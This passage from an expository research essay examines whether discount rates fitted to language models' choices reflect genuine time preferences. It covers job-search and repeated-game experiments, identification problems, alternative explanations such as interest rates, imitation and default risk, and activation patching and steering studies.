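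None of the eight models detectably lowered its threshold as the chance of dying rose. With a benefit of $150 and the same offers, a fully patient agent would lower its threshold from $244 to $223 as the daily chance of dying rose from 1% to 5%. A very impatient agent would hardly react, so this result is evidence that the models do not carefully maximise lifetime income, but it does not show whether they are impatient or follow a rule of thumb.

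Many models identified the prompt as McCall's job-search problem, so the researchers also framed it as the sale of an asset or a good. The estimated discount factor was 0.15 to 0.46 higher in the job version than in the asset version for four models, the same for one, and lower for Phi 4 (by 0.38) and OLMo 2 (by 0.52). Giving the models personas had no meaningful effect. Adding a control vector for risk tolerance to the model's internal activations moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but did not change Gemma 3's.

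Job search with daily offers also makes it hard to tell moderate discount rates apart. In the example with a 1% daily chance of dying, an agent that discounts at 5% a year and one that discounts at 30% have thresholds less than a dollar apart, because the daily risk of dying outweighs either rate. Longer periods between offers and a lower risk of dying would make the difference visible.

### Fitting impatience alongside other flaws

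Abels and colleagues had models make real sequences of decisions, and their Preference-Behavior Model allows for several reasons an agent might neglect the future. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, a player gets back less than a token for each token contributed, but the contribution also benefits the partner. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep unless their joint contribution reaches a threshold. In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

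The model combines two planners. One looks ahead to the end of the game and discounts each future round by δ, while the other considers only the current round. The agent uses the short-sighted planner with probability ω. Each planner turns its values into choice probabilities by softmax, with a choice precision m and an extra weight on repeating the previous action. With probability ε, the agent ignores all of this and picks one of the 11 actions at random:

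P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε / 11

Such a game can reveal δ, for example, when the partner copies the agent's last contribution. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to the partner. By contributing a token, the agent loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 next round, when the partner contributes one more token. A selfish agent therefore contributes if 0.8δ exceeds 0.4, or δ is above 0.5. The returns varied between 0.525 and 0.975, so the δ at which the agent is indifferent ranges from about 0.03 to 0.90 across versions of the game, much as the indifference point varies across items of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire.

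Varying the toss-up point between versions of the game helps separate discounting from short planning. A precise agent with a δ of 0.6 contributes whenever the toss-up point is below 0.6 and otherwise keeps its tokens. An agent with a δ of 1 that plans only one step ahead half the time contributes in about half of its decisions, wherever the toss-up point lies. In a single version of the game, a less precise agent with a δ near the toss-up point could also contribute half the time.

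An agent may also contribute because it is generous. In this example, an agent that puts slightly more than a third of its weight on the partner's payoff contributes even if its δ is zero. The final round distinguishes generosity from patience, because only a generous agent still contributes when there are no later rounds. Pairing the agent with a partner whose contribution never changes does the same, because contributing can't raise what that partner gives later. But a selfish agent contributes nothing in either case, whatever its δ, so these rounds don't help to estimate it.

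The paper reports fitted social preferences but no fitted values of δ or ω. The priors had means of 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for ω. An estimate of δ near 0.8 would therefore be weak evidence about a language model unless the data had clearly narrowed the range of plausible values.

The predictive results are stronger. The researchers gave the language models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own payoff, and tested predictions on scenarios left out of the fit. The full model generally predicted better than a perfect planner with the persona's stated priorities. It also predicted better than a version that kept those priorities fixed but refitted the planning and noise parameters, and better than one that fitted the priorities but assumed near-perfect planning.

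Parameters fitted to one game also predicted choices in another. Without refitting, they were usually at least as accurate as the perfect planner with the persona's priorities, and those from the collective-risk game transferred best. However, these comparisons test all the mechanisms together, and none removes only discounting. They show that allowing for imperfect decisions improves predictions, but not that a discount factor contributes to the improvement.

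The models' answers to one-off questions were a poor guide to how they played the games. Without a persona, the models weighted their own and a partner's payoff about equally in standard allocation tasks, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. The mismatch remained in final rounds, where planning and discounting have no influence, so short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation. A model's answers to questions about money now or later could be just as poor a guide to its patience in a long task, though Abels and colleagues did not test this.

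### One threshold, several agents

Fitting everything together does not guarantee a unique separation between preferences and flawed decision-making, as a job-search example shows. Suppose the benefit is $150 and offers average $200 with a standard deviation of $30, ignoring the chance of dying. The agents in the table behave almost identically under these conditions. The last column shows what each would do if the average offer rose to $250.

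| Agent | Accepts from, average offer $200 | Accepts from, average offer $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient: δ = 0.55 | $180 | $206 |
| δ = 0.9, and dislikes unemployment as much as losing $191 a day | $180 | $224 |
| δ = 0.9, but believes offers average $45 less than they do | $180 | $216 |
| Fully patient, but plans only three days ahead, counting today | $186 | $217 |

The simple formula would assign the last agent a δ of 0.63, although it does not discount. The same agent would get 0.47 if it planned two days ahead and 0.77 if it planned five. Most of the average discount factors that Cook and colleagues found could therefore come from patient agents that look only a few days ahead.

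Human choices can also yield such low discount factors. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) cites an earlier study of households' margarine purchases that estimated a factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a reward keeps about 3% of its value after four weeks. It seems more likely that people don't plan their margarine purchases far ahead than that they care so little about next month.

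The second agent in the table illustrates a general result. Abbring and colleagues prove that for any present bias β and discount factor δ, some set of immediate utilities reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out more generally that different reward functions can have the same likelihood. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The job-search formula gives a single answer only because it assumes that a dollar of wages and a dollar of benefits are equally good and that nothing else about unemployment matters.

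### Changing only the future

Discounting can be estimated by comparing two situations in which an action has the same immediate utility but different future consequences. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Suppose the log-odds of investing are u + βδX, where u is the unknown immediate utility of investing, βδ is the discount factor for the next period, and X is the known gain in that period. If the log-odds are 1.0 when X is 4, then a βδ of 0.5 with a u of −1 fits the observation, but so does a βδ of 0.9 with a u of −2.6. If the log-odds rise to 1.8 when X is 6 and u has not changed, then 2 more units of future gain added 0.8 to the log-odds, so βδ is 0.4 and u is −0.6.

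In observational data, economists have to argue that u stayed the same. In an experiment on a language model, the researcher can change the future offers and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Two thresholds, R₁ and R₂, with average gains G₁ and G₂ above them, then give

δ / (1 − δ) = (R₁ − R₂) / (G₁ − G₂)

The value of being unemployed cancels out. For the impatient agent in the table, the thresholds are 205.5 and 180, a difference of 25.5, and the gains are 45.4 and 24.5, a difference of 20.9. The ratio of these differences is 1.22, so δ is 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.9 for the agent that dislikes unemployment. It fails for the agent with wrong beliefs, giving a δ of 0.75 and a dislike of unemployment, worth $44 a day, that the agent doesn't have. The researcher therefore needs to check beliefs separately, such as by asking the model what offers it expects.

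Separating β from δ is harder still. If an agent gives next period's reward a weight of 0.4, it could have a δ of 0.4 and no present bias, or a δ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5. Distinguishing the two requires decisions with consequences at least two periods ahead, where a reward has a weight of 0.16 for the first agent and 0.32 for the second. Abbring and colleagues show that three periods and two suitable exclusion restrictions can identify both parameters, assuming that the agent correctly foresees its own present bias. Even then, estimates of the product βδ are usually precise but separate estimates of β and δ are not, because the two parameters affect choices in nearly the same way. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people choose to restrict their own future options.

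### Temptation, ignorance or taste?

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much a restriction of this kind can reveal. Its simulated agents, which discount hyperbolically, walk through a small town to find lunch. A "naive" agent expects to stick to its current plan, while a "sophisticated" one predicts its own changes of mind.

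Suppose a doughnut shop worth 6 is three steps away and a vegetarian café worth 11 is five steps away, on a route that passes the shop. With a k of 1 per step, the doughnuts are worth 6/4 = 1.5 at the start and the café 11/6 = 1.83, so the naive agent sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café only 11/3 = 3.67, so the agent goes into the shop. The sophisticated agent foresees this. If a six-step route to the café avoids the shop, the sophisticated agent takes it, because the café is then worth 11/7 = 1.57 at the start, slightly more than the doughnuts at 1.5.

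A researcher who sees only the walk has to consider other explanations. The agent that ended up with doughnuts may not have known about a closer branch of the same shop. The one that took the detour may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues therefore infer utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together, and keep every combination that explains the route.

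People's explanations depended on what they knew about the agent. When the researchers told 120 people that the agent knew the town, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it liked the café, temptation was the most popular explanation for both routes. Participants who had neither piece of information mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop more often than temptation, and the statistical model also ranked those explanations higher. Temptation explains the routes only if the café's appeal falls within a narrow range, where it is strong enough for the agent to set off for the café but too weak for the agent to resist the doughnuts.

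Allowing for changes of mind can reverse the preference inferred from several episodes. In one test, the agent bought doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. A model without changes of mind treated the café trip as noise and inferred a preference for doughnuts. In the model that allowed for them, the single detour outweighed the two purchases, giving a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. That is only a slight lean, and it depends on how much noise the researcher assumes.

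A researcher could offer a language-model agent a similar detour using money. The hyperbolic agent described earlier, with a k of 0.01 per day, prefers $100 in 465 days to $60 in 365 days, but takes the $60 when the time comes. If it foresees this switch, it should be willing at the outset to give up the $60 option for any guaranteed payment above $73 on day 465, which means paying up to $27 to bind itself. An exponential agent has no reason to pay, however impatient, and neither does a naive hyperbolic one. For the test to be meaningful, the researcher would have to let the agent reach the later choice within the same task.

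## Does a fitted discount rate describe a preference?

Fourteen of the sixteen models that Fish and colleagues tested chose between money now and money later as if they discounted at 3.8% to 7.5% a year. A model with no time preference could make much the same choices if it compared each offer with what the money could earn in the meantime. So could a model that was imitating people, advising an imagined user or doubting that the later payment would arrive. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the questions, but not by fitting the same answers more carefully.

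### Other reasons to take the money now

Even an impatient investor should compare an offer with the market. Suppose a bank pays and charges 5% interest, and the offer is $100 now or $108 in a year. An impatient person should still choose the $108, borrow $102.86 against it and spend that today. The choice of payment therefore shouldn't depend on patience, which affects when people spend their money.

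To test for this, a researcher could tell the model that the user's savings account pays 1% in some prompts and 10% in others. If the fitted rate follows the stated one, the usual 5% is an assumption about market interest rates. Fish and colleagues came close to this test when they checked whether models could apply a given rate, but their prompt said the user wanted choices consistent with that rate, so the models were following an instruction. A second test would use rewards that nobody can save or borrow against, such as days without a migraine, because a discount rate for those can't come from a bank's interest rate.

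Models' training data also includes many discounting experiments, so they may answer as participants usually do. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested several families of models on questions originally designed to document human biases. Large advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but on questions about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. We would expect this from a model that gives the correct answer when one exists and otherwise gives the typical human answer. Imitation probably doesn't fully explain discounting, though, because GPT-5's rate of 4.9% is near the bottom of the range found in comparable studies of people.

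A simple test for imitation is to tell the model that most earlier participants in the survey waited, or that most took the money right away. A model that is imitating should follow the reported majority, while an agent with its own time preference has little reason to.

A third possibility is that the rate describes the person the model is advising. Fish and colleagues varied the user's name in a follow-up with six models and 36 names. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the fitted rates, and the name had no significant effect. But a name gives little information about someone's finances, so each model may have answered for the same typical user every time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did respond differently to men's and women's names, in the direction an international survey had found in people, which looks like a guess about the user. In *Temporal Preferences in Language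 Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the two reasoning models made future-oriented choices when the decision-maker was an AI.

One experiment keeps the offer the same and changes who receives the money. One user might have rent due tomorrow, and another might have large savings. If the fitted rate differs between them, it reflects a judgement about the recipient. The researcher could also let the agent choose between a smaller budget for its own task now and a larger one later.

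Doubt about the later payment is the hardest of these explanations to detect, because it can reproduce all three standard discount functions. If there is a constant daily chance h that the payer will cancel, the chance of payment after D days is (1 − h)^D, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1 − h. A single 5% chance of default, whatever the delay, looks like a present bias of 0.95. An agent that is unsure how risky the payer is can look hyperbolic. If its beliefs about the daily risk λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its overall chance of payment is

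∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) × (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kD)

A perfectly patient agent would then have the same indifference points as a hyperbolic discounter.

Small doubts about whether the later payment will arrive can matter when the measured rate is low. An agent that is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year seems to discount at 5%. But if it thinks the chance of default is 3%, the later payment is worth $101.85 on average, and time preference accounts for a rate of only 1.85%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview mentioned default when it turned down a delayed payment. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B cited possible inflation when it took $31 today over $85 in a week, while acknowledging that both payments were guaranteed. Such reasons are weak evidence of what produced the choice, since the same model sometimes gave nearly identical reasons for opposite answers. A better test is to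 tell the agent that an independent bank already holds the later payment in the user's name, which should remove doubt about the payer without changing any time preference.

### How risk attitude changes the rate

Even if none of these explanations applies, the fitted rate depends on how the agent values money. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year. If u(x) is the utility of x dollars, the yearly discount factor is

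δ = u(80) / u(100)

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a payment of 80 now and one of 100 in a year. With linear utility, its yearly discount factor is 80/100 = 0.80, which gives a discount rate of 25%. If utility is the square root of money, the same choice gives a factor of 8.94/10, or about 0.89, and a rate of 12%.

Questions about gambles can reveal the curvature of an agent's utility function. An agent with square-root utility gets 0.5 × √100 = 5 units of expected utility from a coin flip for $100 or nothing, the same as it gets from a certain $25. In the table, utility is money raised to a power c, and the interpretation of the same time choice changes with the agent's answer to the gamble.

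| c | Sure amount as good as the coin flip | Yearly discount factor | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (risk-seeking) | $63 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 1 (linear) | $50 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $40 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.5 (square root) | $25 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 0.25 | $6 | 0.95 | 6% |

*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) used maximum likelihood to estimate risk and time preferences together from choices that adults in Denmark made between gambles and between earlier and later payments. Roughly, the gamble choices determine the curvature of the utility function, and the time choices determine the discount rate given that curvature. Because the participants were generally risk-averse, the estimated discount rates were significantly lower than in earlier studies.

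Goli and Singh based their likelihood for GPT-4 partly on this work, but they assumed that GPT-4 values tokens in proportion to their number. If it instead values them by their square root, its yearly discount rate would be about 73% rather than 200%, because √3 is about 1.73. More questions of the same kind would not settle which is right, because under their choice rule, square-root utility with a 73% rate and half the noise predicts exactly the same choice probabilities as proportional utility with a 200% rate. To distinguish the two, they would also have needed to ask about gambles.

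Even for people, researchers dispute whether gambles measure the right kind of utility curvature. With a language model, a researcher would at least need to present the gambles and the delayed payments in the same format and have the model answer both in the same role. Otherwise, the estimate could combine one imagined user's attitude to risk with another's attitude to time.

### Where the choice forms inside a model

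If a model has a time preference, something inside it should carry that preference from one question to another. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for it in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters and 36 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text.

The study's most direct method was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. In one example, the model chose $20,000 in 6 months when the prompt set an 8-month deadline, but $500,000 in 10 years when the prompt had no deadline. Copying activations from the deadline run into the other run had little effect at layer 20 but switched the choice almost completely at layer 24. The information that decided the answer must therefore have reached the copied position between those layers.

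Patching and three other methods all pointed to layers 17 to 35. These layers make up more than half of the network, which narrows the search only a little. Similar layers also carried information about whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained errors, so the region is not specific to time preference.

More seriously, most of the patching experiments tested how the model handles a deadline. Of the 71 pairs of prompts, 57 had a different deadline in each prompt and only 10 had none in either. As noted earlier, meeting a deadline does not depend on patience. In the pairs without deadlines, the effects were weaker and depended mainly on attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) in layers 21 and 22. Ten pairs are weak evidence for where the model represents its own preference, if it has one.

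Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell short-term from long-term answers using the model's activations. The best classifier, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. But accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so some of the difference between the answers must lie in their wording.

### What steering can show

A classifier can find information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the behaviour, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs.

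Rios-Sialer and colleagues made their vector by subtracting the average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term ones. One pair of answers contrasted troubleshooting with building a team's culture. On 20 test questions, adding the vector at layer 22 raised the log-probability per token of the long-term answers, relative to the short-term ones, by an average of 1.22. They describe this as 3.4 times higher odds, since e^1.22 is about 3.4, but that figure is a ratio per token, not the change in the odds of choosing the answer.

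They also steered the model's replies to 13 open questions, such as how to handle a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from −10 for short-term thinking to +10 for long-term thinking. Steering in one direction raised the average rating by up to 2.7 points, and steering in the other lowered it by up to 5.7. They told Claude to look for time-related keywords, so part of this shift may reflect a change in vocabulary. None of these tests offered money after a delay, so they do not show that the vector changes a discount rate.

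*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports that missing test on the larger Qwen3-32B. Its vector also came from short-term and long-term answers about topics other than money, such as what a team could deliver in 30 days or where it wanted to be in 10 years. The researchers then asked the model to advise a user on 768 offers of money now or later, with delays from an hour to 10 years. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering at layer 40. The multiple is a geometric mean over the 12 delays.

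| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the sum now | Share of offers where the model advised waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

Random vectors of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction, so disturbance alone does not explain the result. Most of the change in the required multiple came at long delays, as should happen if discounting becomes steeper. At 10 years, the model required more than 56 times as much money when steered towards the short term as when steered towards the long term. A general bias towards the word "now" should instead raise the multiple by a similar factor at every delay.

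This is stronger evidence than steering money choices with a vector made from money choices, because the effect transfers from strategy to money. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a "myopia" vector made from money choices. It is computed from activations at the answer letter, on training examples that include a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. Such a vector could change the model's answers to money questions without affecting how it treats time anywhere else.

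The Qwen3-32B experiment still doesn't show what the vector represents. The long-term answers in the training data also tended to be more abstract and less urgent, and the vector affected the model's performance on a travel-planning test. At the strongest setting, the added vector was up to 70% of the size of the activations. The experiment also didn't compare steering with a prompt telling the model to think long-term, which might have had the same effect.

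Steering also doesn't rule out the other explanations for impatient choices. Steering towards the short term might lower the model's estimate of how likely payment is, or make it more likely to assume that the user needs cash. Researchers could ask the steered model how likely payment is and what it assumes about the user. If those answers stayed the same while its choices changed, a change in time preference would be more plausible. They could also remove the vector's direction from the activations of an unsteered model. If its choices then no longer depended on the delay, that would be evidence that the model normally relies on this direction.

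### When steering risk also changes discounting

Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, made a vector from risk-averse and risk-seeking answers and used it to steer several models. Steering a model towards risk seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it towards risk aversion raised it. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in people, where the more risk-averse are more patient. The vector had only a weak effect on how the models divided money with someone else, and that effect varied between models. In a talk on the same work, Leng (2026) concludes that the risk vector also governs time preference.

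However, curved utility could produce this result without any change in time preference. Take an agent with a fixed yearly discount factor of 0.89. With linear utility, it is indifferent between $89 now and $100 in a year. If steering makes it more risk-averse, so that its utility becomes the square root of money, it will accept $80 now instead of $100 in a year. A researcher who calculates the discount rate from the dollar amounts will see it rise from 12% to 25%. Doubt about payment would also raise the calculated rate, since a more risk-averse agent has more reason to avoid a payment that may not arrive.

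Researchers could separate these possibilities by estimating utility curvature and discounting together, as Andersen and colleagues did for people, at each steering strength. If the discount factor still changed with steering strength after correcting for curvature, the case for a link between risk and time preferences would be much stronger. The result already suggests that a discount rate estimated without measuring risk attitude is hard to interpret.

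### Is a stable pattern of choices enough?

A common view in economics is that an agent has a preference if its choices are consistent enough to summarise with a utility function, whatever produces them. Fish and colleagues take a similar view of language models, considering a fitted discount rate meaningful if the model answers consistently and can apply a rate when given one. They conclude that the models they tested have coherent time preferences by this standard.

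There is a good case for saying that a fitted discount rate describes a preference. We say that people prefer to wait without asking how their brains work, and their answers about money also reflect interest rates and distrust as well as patience. Someone who delegates a decision mainly needs to know what the agent will choose. A stable rate that predicts new choices provides this, even if the agent first acquired it by imitating human answers.

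Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude from their questionnaire experiments that language models lack the stable preferences that people have. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested also did not respond to delay and reward as discounting predicts. Part of the disagreement with Fish and colleagues comes from the choice of models. The first two studies mainly examined small open-weight models, whose estimates often changed with the prompt, while Fish and colleagues mainly tested frontier models.

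The objection to calling a fitted rate a preference applies even when a model's answers are consistent. A model might answer every question about dollars as if it discounted at exactly 5%, yet show no sign of that rate when it plans for a user's health or a software project. The 5% would accurately describe its answers about dollars but not how much it values the future.

Fish and colleagues accept much of this point. They call it the "gold standard" for a score to predict a model's behaviour outside the test. Their evidence for such predictions comes from a separate test, in which models traded a company's revenue against equal pay for its workers, and the scores matched other researchers' measurements of political bias. They did not test whether the patience scores predict anything beyond choices about money. Abels and colleagues used parameters fitted to one game to predict choices in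 another, but they did not isolate how much discounting contributed. The Qwen3-32B steering experiment is the closest evidence so far that something inside a model connects time-related choices across tasks.

An agent can also have a preference about time without having a discount rate. GPT-3.5 ignored the interest on offer, and Goli and Singh call its choices lexicographic, meaning that the amount matters only when the delays are equal. That is a consistent way to rank offers, so an economist could call it a preference, even though no value of k describes it.

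How we interpret a fitted rate matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a user whose savings account pays 10% asks a model with a fitted rate of 5% about an offer that pays 6% for waiting a year. If the 5% is a fixed time preference applied to every offer, the model will advise waiting. If it came from an assumption about interest rates, the model should advise taking the money now and saving it, which would leave the user better off.
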